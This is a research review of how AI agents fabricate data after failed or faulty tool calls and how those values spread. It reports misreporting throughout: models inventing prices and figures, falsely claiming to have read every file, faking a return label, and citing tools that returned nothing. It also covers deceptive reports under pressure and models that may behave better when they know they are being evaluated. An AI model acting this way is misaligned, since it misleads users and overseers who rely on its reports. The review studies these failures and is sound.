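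When Li and colleagues tested models on live commercial services, 94 conversations ended with a search that returned zero records because the service had not recognised a search term. In 41% of these conversations, the model told the user that no such records existed, though sometimes with a caveat. Li and colleagues counted invented figures separately and found them in 12%. One model answered "5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies" after its tool had returned nothing.

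Under Singh's broad definition, these conversations would have a fabrication rate of up to 53%, close to Singh's 56.6%. If only invented figures count, the rate is 12%, much closer to the 8.1% that Sethi and colleagues found for empty results. The models and tasks differ, so these matches may be partly luck, but they suggest that the two studies' rates differ mostly because of how each defines fabrication.

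There is a good case against the broad definition, because a working service also returns an empty list when it finds no matches. A model that treated every empty list as a failure would raise false alarms about customers who haven't ordered anything. When a failed call returns the same payload as a genuine "none", the service is at fault, and it seems harsh to call the model's reading a fabrication.

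That defence is weaker for the payload with the error code, `{"status": 200, "message": "errorcode_x74"}`. Its status indicates success, but the message looks like an error and there is no list, not even an empty one. The GPT models fabricated most on this payload, treating the code as a sign that there was no relevant data.

What the user asked also matters. Singh's requests include whether a company has any open compliance violations and what a patient is allergic to. An unsupported "none" clears the company or implies to a nurse that a drug is safe. It is as much a value as $4.18, and a model that states it without support has fabricated it. "No profile data available" is different because it gives the user no answer and leaves them free to look elsewhere. The 56.6% therefore overstates how often models make up data, but it includes some errors that could do more harm than a wrong price.

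Singh's overall rate is also higher because it excludes 84 of the 480 runs. In most of these, a Llama model kept retrying until it hit a limit. Llama 3.1 8B lost 57 of its 120 runs to these retries or to invalid calls, so its 74.6% rate is based on only 63 answers. Sethi and colleagues included runs without an answer in the total, reasoning that a model that gives no answer has not fabricated one. Counting Singh's runs the same way would lower the overall rate to 46.7% (224 of 480).

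### Why the figures disagree

A model's fabrication rate can vary widely between studies, so a company cannot look up a single figure before buying the model. Llama 3.1 8B, which appears in three of the four studies, performed worst in Singh's study, at 74.6%, and in Kaynar and colleagues', at 25.9%. In Zhu and colleagues' study, it was the best of six models, with false success in 6.0% of replies, while the much more capable Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest rate, at 34.0%.

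User pressure may explain part of this reversal. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, the rate rose mainly because models did what a demanding user asked, and more capable models may be better at following such demands. The study wasn't designed to test that explanation. In the other three studies, nobody pressed the model for an answer, so the result depended on whether the model noticed that something had gone wrong.

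The number of steps also matters. A model that receives one failed payload and writes one reply has little to misunderstand. In a task with seven tool calls, a bad value can enter at the second call and look like an established fact by the seventh. Longer tasks also produce ordinary mistakes, such as adding the wrong column, and comparing the model's answer with the correct one does not distinguish these from fabrication.

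This affects RetryRealistic most. In 118 of its 2,100 runs, the agent never made the call the researchers had broken, so any wrong answer in those runs had another cause. Kaynar and colleagues also ran each task without a fault but report no error rate for those runs. If, for instance, agents gave wrong answers in 5% of the fault-free runs, about 5 percentage points of the 17.3% would not be due to tool failure.

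By contrast, the 38.3% rate for partial data is probably too low. In 84 of the 307 runs where that fault was applied, it changed nothing, for example because the query had returned only one row, so the rate when a payload was actually cut short is probably higher.

False claims of success occur even when every tool works. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files, with no broken tools and no pressure. The agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, and in just over half of those runs they explicitly claimed to have read everything. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 48 of its 100 runs and GPT-5.6 Terra in 28 of 100. Zhu and colleagues also tested both models. Some of what looks like a reaction to a failed tool may therefore be a broader tendency to report work as finished.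 This tendency seems to show up mostly in long jobs, since the same two models made almost no false claims when one tool had visibly failed and the user asked a neutral question.

The best figure to plan with comes from the study that most resembles the application. For an agent that looks up single values, the starting point is the row for the agent's most common failure in the results of Sethi and colleagues. An agent that combines several files or tables is closer to RetryRealistic, and a chat assistant with impatient customers is closer to the scenarios of Zhu and colleagues.

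### Who scored the answers

Three of the studies used another language model to label the answers. Sethi and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, although model judges tend to favour text that resembles their own. A single annotator checked 30 answers and agreed with the judge on 94.4% of those within the tool's scope. The judge had correctly identified all ten fabrications in the sample. Thirty answers is a small check for a study whose main finding depends on differences between eight types of failure. The contrast between signalled and unsignalled failures is large enough that a fair number of wrong labels would not remove it, but they might change the order of the middle rows.

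Singh used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the judge. In a first check, the annotator agreed with all 30 of the judge's labels but could see them, so the agreement is weak evidence that the labels were right. In a second check with the labels hidden, the annotator agreed on 29 of 32. Half of that second sample consisted of unfaithful refusals, so it contains only a few of the disputed "no data" replies. Singh also reports that the GPT models lost no runs, but the results include only 117 of 120 for GPT-4o mini. This discrepancy is too small to change the conclusions.

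Kaynar and colleagues had the advantage of a correct answer to compare with. They used Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, and another Claude model agreed with it on 94% of a sample. When two models sorted runs into detailed categories such as "retry loop" or "drift", they agreed on only 67%, so the researchers settled on three simple outcomes. The reported agreement is between models, so it would not reveal a mistake that Claude models share.

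Zhu and colleagues are the exception, since people scored all 3,600 replies by hand using fixed rules. But they report no second set of human scores, so their results don't show how often another person would have disagreed.

### Newer and stronger models

None of the four studies tested the strongest models available by October 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Singh's models date from 2024. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 are smaller, cheaper models from 2025. Only Zhu and colleagues included recent models from the leading companies' main lines, and three of their six models are small. The studies don't measure ability on a common scale, so we can't tell how much lower their rates would be with a better model.

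*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment applications. It added pressures such as an order from a manager, a threat to the agent's future use, or a corrupted file, and checked the agent's report against the record of what it had done. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reports were misleading 24.84% of the time, compared with 14.98% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 12.66% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.73% for GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 5 gave no misleading report in 472 judged runs.

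Some of the misleading reports were fabrications after a failed call. GLM 5.3 FlashX was asked to return some Amazon orders and got only login and interface errors, but it invented return numbers and reported that the returns had gone through. Another agent could not read a return label, so it created a text file with the original filename and emailed that instead. This agent scored higher on task completion than one that told the user about the problem.

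These rates cover every kind of misleading report, including omissions, so they can't be used to update the figures in the opening table. They also depend on the judgments of Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was one of the nine models tested. It reached no firm verdict on 72 of GPT-6 Astra's 477 runs (about 15%) and marked only seven as misleading.

Still, the low rates for the newest models are encouraging, and they are probably due at least partly to better models. Claude Opus 5's results also give buyers a reason not to rely on these rates too heavily. In the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues, where every tool worked and nobody applied pressure, the model falsely claimed in 36 of 100 runs that it had read every file.

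## Why models fill the gap

A model that receives `{"status":"ok","data":null}` from a price service could write "the service returned nothing" as easily as "$4.18". Researchers have proposed several reasons why it sometimes invents a price. Some concern how developers train and grade models, and others concern how the model handles a particular payload. No single reason covers every case. For example, the best explanation for a wrong total computed from half a table does little to explain a price invented from an empty field.

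### Where the number comes from

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to imitate a very large body of text. In post-training, developers adjust it to follow instructions, answer questions and use tools, partly by rewarding good responses.

Pretraining is enough to explain why the model can produce a figure like $4.18. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, showed that a pretrained model that predicts text well will state some plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations, even under ideal conditions. This happens because many facts follow no pattern. A person's name gives no clue to their birthday, so a model that has not learned the date can only produce a plausible date. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend this result. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the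 training data appear exactly once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

A customer's bank balance is an extreme case, since the training data do not contain it even once.

This doesn't explain why the model fails to report that it lacks the figure. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never make a false statement. Post-training should teach a model when to give that answer, but they argue that the usual way of grading models works against this.

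### Grading that rewards a guess

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A student taking such a test should always guess, since a guess might earn a point and can't lose one. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, argue that models tuned to do well on these tests learn to guess for the same reason. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its scoring guide could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained made-up information.

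They apply the argument to tools as well: right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when a search fails to produce a confident answer.

Their remedy is to take points off for errors and to state the penalty in the question. The tester picks a confidence level *t* between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. Suppose the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right. Its expected score from answering is:

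*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Answering beats abstaining when this is greater than zero, which means:

*p* > (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − *t*), which is positive, gives:

*p* − *pt* > *t* − *pt*

The *pt* terms cancel, leaving *p* > *t*, so the model does best by answering only when its confidence is above the stated level.

If *t* is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives the penalty at this level as 2, which doesn't match its formula.) At 60% confidence, answering has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain. At 80%, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. Ordinary grading has no penalty for wrong answers (*t* = 0), so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right is worth making.

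A company can use the same formula to decide how sure an agent should be before it acts. If a wrong answer does *k* times as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold is *k*/(1 + *k*). If a forbidden purchase does 99 times as much harm as a correct one does good, the agent should buy only when it is more than 99% sure of the price. Its confidence in a guess made from a null payload will be far below that threshold. Kalai and colleagues agree that penalties should ideally reflect real harm, but consider this impractical for general tests because the harm depends on the application.

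Ordinary grading can make a much less reliable model look slightly better. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published with the model, gives results for two small models without web access on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two columns below show those results scored under the scoring rules, with each rate treated as a share of all questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Score with no penalty | Score with a 1-point penalty |
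|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 0.24 | −0.51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 0.22 | −0.04 |

The older o4-mini scores higher than the newer model under ordinary grading, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. Deducting just 0.05 points per error would put the newer model ahead.

The incentive to guess is real, but its effect on what models do after a failed tool call is less certain. Kalai and colleagues prove what an ideal test-taker would do and show that many tests reward guessing, but they do not train the same model under two grading schemes to see whether its behaviour changes. The incentive is also very small for private data, since a guess at someone's balance to the cent will almost never earn a point. It might earn one if the grader is another language model, which Kalai and colleagues warn can accept a plausible wrong answer.

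The theory also does not easily explain why signalled and unsignalled failures differ. A guessed balance is as likely to be right after a timeout as after an empty result, yet Sethi and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash was dishonest far more often after an empty result. Grading may make a model more willing to answer in general, but something about the payload affects whether it answers in a particular case.

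### Faulty data that passes for good data

Kaynar and colleagues checked whether, as one might expect, agents invent values under pressure, when a call has failed repeatedly and the steps are running out. In RetryRealistic, their test environment with deliberately broken tools, they counted how often each agent repeated the same visibly failing call when a retry could not fix the fault.

| Retries | Runs | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
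|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1,322 | 20.7% | 34.3% | 45.1% |
| 2 | 84 | 11.9% | 69.0% | 19.0% |
| 3 or more | 129 | 7.0% | 82.2% | 10.9% |

The agents that kept retrying were the least likely to fabricate, the opposite of what the pressure explanation predicts. Kaynar and colleagues instead attribute most fabrication to silent ingestion, in which an agent uses faulty data without questioning it.

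The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, partly because of how retries were counted. A query that returns half a table reports success, so the agent sees no failure to retry. Those runs fall in the top row and raise its fabrication rate. When the fault was a denied permission or a required login, agents fabricated in 11% to 15% of runs regardless of how often they retried. Retrying probably does little to prevent fabrication, and mostly shows that the agent could tell the call had failed.

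Agents repeated the call at most once in 554 of the 609 runs (91%) where a fault that left data partial or malformed took effect, and 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in fabrication. Too few agents repeated the call more often to show whether doing so would have helped.

The strongest evidence is the earlier experiment, which changed only the payload. Fabrication rose from 16.0% to 35.2% of runs when misleading partial data replaced a message that the data were unavailable, so the increase must come from the payload.

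Kaynar and colleagues also added an instruction to report unavailable data and never make up a value. It cut fabrication from 15% to 6% of runs after a permission error, but with partial data the rate went from 38% to 40%. Partial data already looked like a complete answer to the agents, so the instruction did not seem to apply.

Silent ingestion explains the wrong total from half a table, but it doesn't explain the $4.18 price, because a null payload contains no number to accept. It doesn't explain the 16.0% either, because the payload in those runs contained an explicit notice that the data were unavailable. In both cases the agent has to get its figure from somewhere other than the payload.

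### When memory competes with the tool

For public facts, that other source may be the training data. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) measures how often models replace a tool's answer with another value, such as one they may remember. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 tasks, the model needs a tool, and the tool returns a value chosen to contradict what the model probably learned in training. A stock-price tool might return $247.83 when the training data suggest about $180. The other 250 are general questions that the model should answer without a tool.

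Every tool in the benchmark works, so the results don't measure silent fallback. They show how often a model fails to use good data that it could have had. Soni separates three ways of failing:

- In a skipped call, the model never makes a valid call to the tool it needs.
- With an ignored result, the model calls the tool but does not use the data it returns.
- With an invented addition, the model calls the tool but adds figures or other details that the tool never returned.

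Grok-4.3 scored highest of the 19 models, using the tool cleanly in 86.33% of the tasks that needed one. The table compares it with five of the others.

| Model | Clean use | Skipped call | Ignored result | Invented addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.33% | 11.80% | 1.74% | 0.13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.28% | 15.64% | 4.41% | 0.67% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.14% | 14.17% | 5.48% | 1.20% |
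| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.84% | 17.45% | 4.30% | 2.42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.58% | 24.23% | 11.17% | 2.02% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.32% | 20.64% | 30.43% | 1.61% |

Skipped calls were the most common failure for every model except Llama 3.1 8B. Soni counts both refusals and answers made up without the tool as skipped calls, but the made-up answers can do more harm. GLM-4-9B and Mistral 7B, which Soni left out of the ranking, made no valid calls, though the software that reads Mistral's calls may have been partly to blame. In several cases, these two models wrote "Per", then the name of a tool, then a plausible figure. A buyer who read "Per get_price, the unit price is $4.18" would have no reason to suspect that the price was made up.

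How often a model ignores a tool's result is the closest test of whether memory overrides the tool, and most models did well on it. Seventeen of the 19 ignored the result in fewer than 6% of tasks. But Soni helped them in the finance tasks by telling them in the prompt that the most important rule was to treat the tool's value as the truth, even if it contradicted their training. Models may do worse in an application without such a rule.

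Finance had the highest rate of ignored results, with a median of 12.24% among those 17 models, compared with 0.68% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that familiar share prices and financial ratios compete with the tool's values. These medians come from a strict text-matching rule that can miss a faithful paraphrase, so they are higher than the rates in the table. Soni does not claim to know whether the models recalled the wrong values from memory or made them up.

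The low rates for ignored results are weak evidence of what happens when a tool breaks, because in ToolFailBench the model always has a fresh value to use instead of the remembered one. After a null payload, it has only the remembered value. Memory probably explains why Claude Opus 5.5 kept answering questions about public facts after a failed search, but it can't explain an invented balance for a fictional bank account.

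### Whether reasoning helps or hurts

Many agents write out their reasoning before each action. When Kaynar and colleagues removed this step, the share of correct answers hardly changed (45.6% with reasoning and 45.5% without), but fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% of runs. It rose for all four models and every type of fault. With partial data, it rose from 38% to 52%. The researchers think writing out the reasoning gives the agent a chance to notice that a result looks incomplete before using it.

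Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) seem to find the opposite in *The Reasoning Trap*, where they argue that training a model to reason makes it more likely to hallucinate tools. They wrote requests that each needed one of 296 tools, then withheld the tool. The model had no tools in one version of the test and only an irrelevant one in the other, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. It should have said that it lacked the right tool. It failed if it invented one, sometimes along with the tool's output, or tried to use the irrelevant one.

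In their main experiment, Yin and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to use tools. They used reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts at a task. Only one copy had to write out its reasoning before acting.

| Training | Hallucination with no tool | Hallucination with an irrelevant tool | Tool-use score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
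| Tool use without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Tool use with reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

Training the model on mathematics problems, without tools, also raised both hallucination rates, so too much practice with tools can't be the whole explanation. A version of the model trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 hallucinated in 74.3% of the tests with no tool, up from 34.8%.

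Reasoning may not be the only cause of the jump to 90.2%. The copy that reasoned also learned much more from its training, scoring 0.45 on tool use against 0.28 for the other copy. Some of its extra hallucinations may come from a stronger habit of calling tools. In the test with an irrelevant tool, the prompt for reasoning models also told them to think and then make function calls, which does little to encourage a model to decline.

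The two studies mostly measured different things. Kaynar and colleagues took finished models, removed the written reasoning, and examined their answers after a tool returned an error or bad data. Yin and colleagues changed how they trained a model and examined whether it went ahead when the right tool did not exist. A missing tool returns no data, so the model has no faulty output to detect by reasoning. Both findings could hold for the same model. Reasoning training could make it more likely to proceed without a tool, while writing out its reasoning could still help it notice that a table is incomplete.

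One comparison by Yin and colleagues is closer to the experiment by Kaynar and colleagues. Qwen3 models have a thinking mode that a developer can turn on or off without retraining. Turning it on had these effects:

| Model | No tool, thinking off | No tool, thinking on | Irrelevant tool, thinking off | Irrelevant tool, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1% | 5.4% | 36.2% | 56.8% |
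| Qwen3-32B | 5.1% | 8.8% | 46.6% | 50.7% |

Here, hallucination was more common with written reasoning, but three of the four increases are under 5 percentage points. The smallest is about four answers out of 296 and could easily be chance. The large increase for Qwen3-8B is harder to dismiss, so developers have some reason to worry if their agent may face requests that none of its tools can handle.

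The result from Kaynar and colleagues is more relevant to the purchasing agent, whose price tool exists but returns bad data. Before turning off reasoning to save time or money, a company should check how the agent handles bad data without it.

### Training models to admit failure

If developers' rewards encourage models to guess, rewarding them for admitting failure should reduce guessing. According to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's earlier models would make up information when a tool was unreliable. OpenAI therefore gave gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, tasks it could not fully complete and rewarded it for admitting this. In some tasks, OpenAI disabled the tools or made them return error codes. In others, it left out an image the user was asking about, or gave the model a coding job that needed a network connection it did not have.

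OpenAI then compared the model with o3, its previous leading reasoning model. These self-reported rates are the share of responses that OpenAI classed as deceptive, meaning that they misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions.

| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |
| Coding tasks | 47% | 17% |

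These are large improvements, though GPT-5 still misled the user in 11% of cases. The results fit the argument about grading, since the behaviour changed after OpenAI changed what it rewarded, but they can't prove it because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways.

The rate for o3 also suggests that models may mislead users even when a tool signals its failure. Sethi and colleagues found almost no dishonest answers after an explicit error, but o3 misled the user in 61% of cases in OpenAI's test, where OpenAI describes the broken tools as disabled or returning error codes. The two tests used different models and tasks, and OpenAI's definition of deception covers more than invented values.

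OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking on the same kinds of failure it tested, so the improvement may be smaller for other kinds. A tool that returns an error code is easier to recognise as broken than one that reports success and returns an old price. The model may also have behaved better because it was being tested. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 showed awareness of being evaluated for alignment in 14% of samples. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, could not rule out that GPT-5 behaves worse in real use.

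Training for honesty can also make a model less useful. Yin and colleagues tried to repair their model, which had hallucinated in 90.2% of the tests with no tool. They trained it on pairs of responses, favouring admitting that the right tool was missing over inventing one, and calling an available tool properly over refusing. The hallucination rate fell to 55.8%, but the tool-use score also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34. Telling the model not to use tools it had not been given lowered the hallucination rate only to 87.5%.

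Yin and colleagues conclude that reducing hallucination unavoidably makes a model less useful, but their evidence comes from only one small model and two remedies. OpenAI's results on SimpleQA suggest that the loss can be small. The share of questions gpt-5-thinking-mini got right was 2 percentage points lower than o4-mini's, and the share it got wrong was 49 points lower. Those questions did not involve tools, so the results don't establish how much usefulness an agent would lose by hallucinating less.

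Later system cards describe further progress, but they use broader measures, so their results can't be compared with the 61% and 11% figures. In the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI tested for deception on prompts representative of ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports the same kind of test, with some results better than GPT-5.4 Thinking's and some worse. The rate of fabricated facts appeared to rise, but OpenAI suspects that some of the apparent fabrications were false alarms caused by how it removes personal details from conversations before testing, and says it will investigate.

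Anthropic's published results are also indirect. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of whether a model claims to have tools it was not given or invents the contents of missing inputs. This is close to silent fallback, but the clearest comparisons with Claude Opus 4.6 come from other tests. Opus 4.6 was honest about questions with false premises 76.0% of the time, and Mythos Preview 80.0%. On MASK, which pressures a model to assert things it believes to be false, Opus 4.6 scored 90.3% and Mythos Preview 95.4%. For the later Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports markedly better honesty in agent tasks and says the model was much less likely than any predecessor to leave flawed code unreported.

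OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes the model's better behaviour to changes throughout training, from the choice of pretraining data to grading in reinforcement learning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The independent tests by Zhang and colleagues also found far fewer misleading reports from GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI's flags cover many kinds of misbehaviour, so a company can't use them to estimate how often the model would invent a price after a failed lookup. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

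## How an invented value becomes an action

An invented price does no harm until something acts on it. The purchasing agent's figure of $4.18 cost the company money because the agent passed it to the order tool. The agent might also have sent it to another agent, saved it in a database or put it in a report for a manager.

Right after the failed lookup, the log contains everything needed to catch the error: the name of the price tool, the time of the call and the null payload. Later steps receive the invented price with very little of this information.

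| Route | What moves on | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|
| Next tool call | `"unit_price": 4.18` | The null payload and the name of the price tool. The order's own timestamp replaces the time of the lookup. |
| Message to another agent | "The part costs $4.18, 16% below the limit" | The payload and the time, which remain in the first agent's log |
| Memory or database | "Part 7731: $4.18" | Any sign that the lookup failed. The date of saving replaces the date of the lookup. |
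| Report to a person | "Order total: $1,672" | The source and time, and possibly the unit price itself |

### The next tool call

An application usually checks a tool call against a schema, which lists the fields the tool accepts and the type of each. Suppose the order tool requires the price to be a number above zero, and the company's code adds the $5 limit.

| Price in the order | Is a number | Above zero | Below $5 | Order goes through |
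|---|---|---|---|---|
| `"#Zx!!"` | No | – | – | No |
| `null` | No | – | – | No |
| 0 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 6.90 (the true price) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 4.18 (invented) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the invented price passes the checks, because they test a value's form and range, and language models are very good at producing values with the right form. None of the checks compares the price with what the price tool returned.

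In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), Gurram tested how one wrong but well-formed argument affects an agent's final answer. The test software intercepted the agent's first tool call and changed one argument, for example from London to Manchester or from one patient's identifier to another's, then let the call run. Across 1,085 pairs of runs on seven models, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% without the change to 74.5% with it. Both figures are high partly because the software often ended a run before the agent's tool call had executed. In the 376 pairs where the altered call ran without an error, wrong answers rose from 26.3% to 71.0%.

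GPT-4o-mini showed a rise of only 2.9 percentage points, but many of its calls failed the schema check or never ran, so the wrong value could not spread in those cases.

Agents rarely recovered. In 286 pairs, the change turned a right answer into a wrong one, and in 157 of these the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument. Gurram planted these errors, so the experiment concerns bad values in general rather than invented ones in particular. Invented prices are probably harder to recover from. An agent that receives the weather for Manchester can look back and see that the user asked about London, but nothing in the purchasing agent's conversation contains the true price.

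### A message to another agent

Some companies divide a job among several agents, which pass their results along as text. If the purchasing agent sends a budgeting agent the invented price of $4.18 for the part, the budgeting agent has no payload to check it against. It might then report only the total of $1,672, and anyone who wants to check the price must first work out that the total is a unit price multiplied by 400.

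In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) measured how such changes affect detection. They built a chain of four agents. The first extracted figures from company filings, the second calculated changes and ratios, the third wrote a report, and the fourth reviewed the report without seeing the filings. The researchers altered 346 figures in the first agent's output, changing dollar amounts by 15% to 40%. They then asked GPT-4o, which also had no access to the filings, to flag suspicious claims at each stage.

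| Output examined | Altered figures flagged |
|---|---|
| Extracted figures | 72.0% |
| Calculations | 60.4% |
| Written report | 53.2% |
| Reviewed report | 50.9% |

Part of the decline may be harmless, since a later agent can drop a figure and leave nothing to flag. But when Singh and Pawar ran the chain with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no added checks, 60.7% of the altered figures remained in the final report. The reviewing agent could look only for contradictions, and a wrong cost doesn't contradict a growth rate calculated from it.

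Altered figures were hardest to catch when they were plausible. Four models that examined the extracted figures flagged 71% to 98% of the altered percentages but only 49% to 86% of the altered dollar amounts. A ten-point jump in profit margin looks odd, whereas a large company's costs could easily be 13% higher than they are. No tool failed in this experiment, but an invented price is also hard to catch if the model picks a typical one.

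### Memory and databases

Many agents save facts for later sessions. If the purchasing agent saves the invented price as "Part 7731: $4.18", the null payload stays in the old session's log. A week later, another agent looks up the part, and the memory tool correctly returns the saved 4.18. The number now appears in a payload, so it would pass a grounding test that checked only the current session. Someone would have to trace the note back to the session that created it to discover that the original lookup returned no price.

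Wrong values in memory tend to stay there and get used. *MemDoctor* (2026) reports that planting wrong values raised an agent's failure rate by 43 percentage points. At the end of the dialogue, 80% of them were still in memory, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the altered record. Failures rose by 10 points when other records or images still supported the right answer, and by 68 points when the agent had no other evidence. An agent is in the latter position when a price exists only in its own note.

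Agents also write unsupported notes without anyone planting them. In the audit in *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), about a fifth of the entries had no support in the conversation that preceded them.

Even when an agent saves a value with a warning, the warning can be lost. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined how two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, stored proposals put to their users, including some that the users never accepted. Hermes kept outdated values after a revision in 27% to 47% of cases. When a proposal had limits, OpenJarvis preserved them in only 4% to 11% of cases. An agent that saved "$4.18 last year, for budgeting only" might therefore retrieve only "$4.18".

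Correcting the note may not be enough, because copies accumulate. *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (2026) describes how an agent retrieves an old record, uses it and writes the result back, so that several versions of the same claim compete with a later correction. These versions look like independent evidence although they share one source. In a company database, ordinary programs may also read the value, and they cannot recognize that a price is implausible.

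### A report to a person

A manager reading a list of 50 part prices sees nothing unusual about the one a model made up. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) shows how a low error rate can still affect many readers. Of 77,272 claims in 1,440 memos, sources refuted only 1.17% to 1.77%, but 37% to 41% of the memos contained at least one refuted claim. The memos averaged about 54 claims each, so a reader who checks five claims at random in a memo with one wrong claim has a 5/54, or about 9%, chance of finding it. The study counted errors of every kind, and the models that wrote the memos had no deliberately broken tools.

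People also shorten reports as they pass them up an organisation. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave two models quarterly filings and earnings call transcripts from large American companies, and asked whether each document supported a bearish, neutral or bullish view. They then replaced each document with a short summary by GPT-5.4 mini and asked again.

| Source | View changed after a summary | View changed on rereading the original |
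|---|---|---|
| Quarterly filings | 31.5% | 7.0% |
| Earnings calls | 24.9% | 5.7% |

The right-hand column matters because a model's decision can change without any new information. Summaries still had a large additional effect, even though they could be factually correct. Caveats, comparisons and other context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. When Lee and colleagues restored omitted context to the summaries that had changed a decision on a filing, the model returned to its original decision in 37% of cases, compared with 16% to 19% when they added the same number of other facts.

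This study concerns lost context, and models made all the decisions, so it doesn't show how often a human investor would change course. It does suggest that a disclosed fallback can become a silent one later. Suppose an agent writes that similar parts used to cost about $4 and that it could not confirm today's price. If a summary keeps the $4 but leaves out that it is unconfirmed, the next reader gets an unsupported price with no warning, even though the agent reported it correctly.

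### When the agent has doubts

An agent sometimes notices that a value looks wrong and uses it anyway. In an experiment published by Search Engine Journal, nine models shopped for Christmas presents among made-up listings. In 3,240 of the shopping trips, one of the ten listings was an obvious fake, with a perfect rating from tens of thousands of reviews and a price between a fifth and a quarter of the others. The models bought the fake in 37% of those trips.

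Models wrote that a deal looked suspicious 315 times, and in 137 of those cases (43%) they bought the fake. Claude Sonnet, for instance, wrote that an air fryer's price was low enough to suggest a trap, then chose it because nothing else in the data did. The models could have asked the shopper a question before buying, but in the 315 cases they did so only ten times, always about the size of some slippers.

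The bad data came from the listings, so no model invented a price. Only one person ran the test. Some models' reasoning is hidden, so the true number of doubts may be higher. Results also varied widely between models. Claude Opus never bought the fake in 360 trips, while Claude Haiku bought it in 216. The instructions also affected the results, with models buying the fake in 53% of trips when the shopper wanted the best value and in 19% when the shopper stated no preference.

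*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests more systematically whether agents stop when they should. It uses 263 pairs of tasks in simulated applications. The agent should act in one version of each task, while the other version differs in a single detail, such as a broken tool, that means the agent should decline or ask for clarification. An agent earns credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

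The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right. On the pairs with a failed tool, scores ranged from 25.1% for DeepSeek V3.2 to 76.1% for GPT-5.5. Models lost some of the points by making mistakes on the ordinary version of the task. On the tool-failure pairs where they completed that version, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 always stopped correctly when the tool failed, but DeepSeek V3.2 did so only 31.0% of the time. Many agents can therefore recognise a broken tool, although the benchmark measures whether they stop and doesn't count invented values.

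Failures were more worrying when the reason to stop appeared during the task, as with a failed tool or conflicting records. In 74% of these failures, the agent had already received the relevant tool result but carried on, as in the case of the suspicious air fryer.

### Whether a reviewer notices

A company might add a second model to review each answer. Kaynar and colleagues tried this in an early version of their oversight system, in which a stronger model judged whether an agent had fabricated its final answer. Of the reviewer's 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones. The reviewer could not verify the facts it was judging, and the researchers replaced the method.

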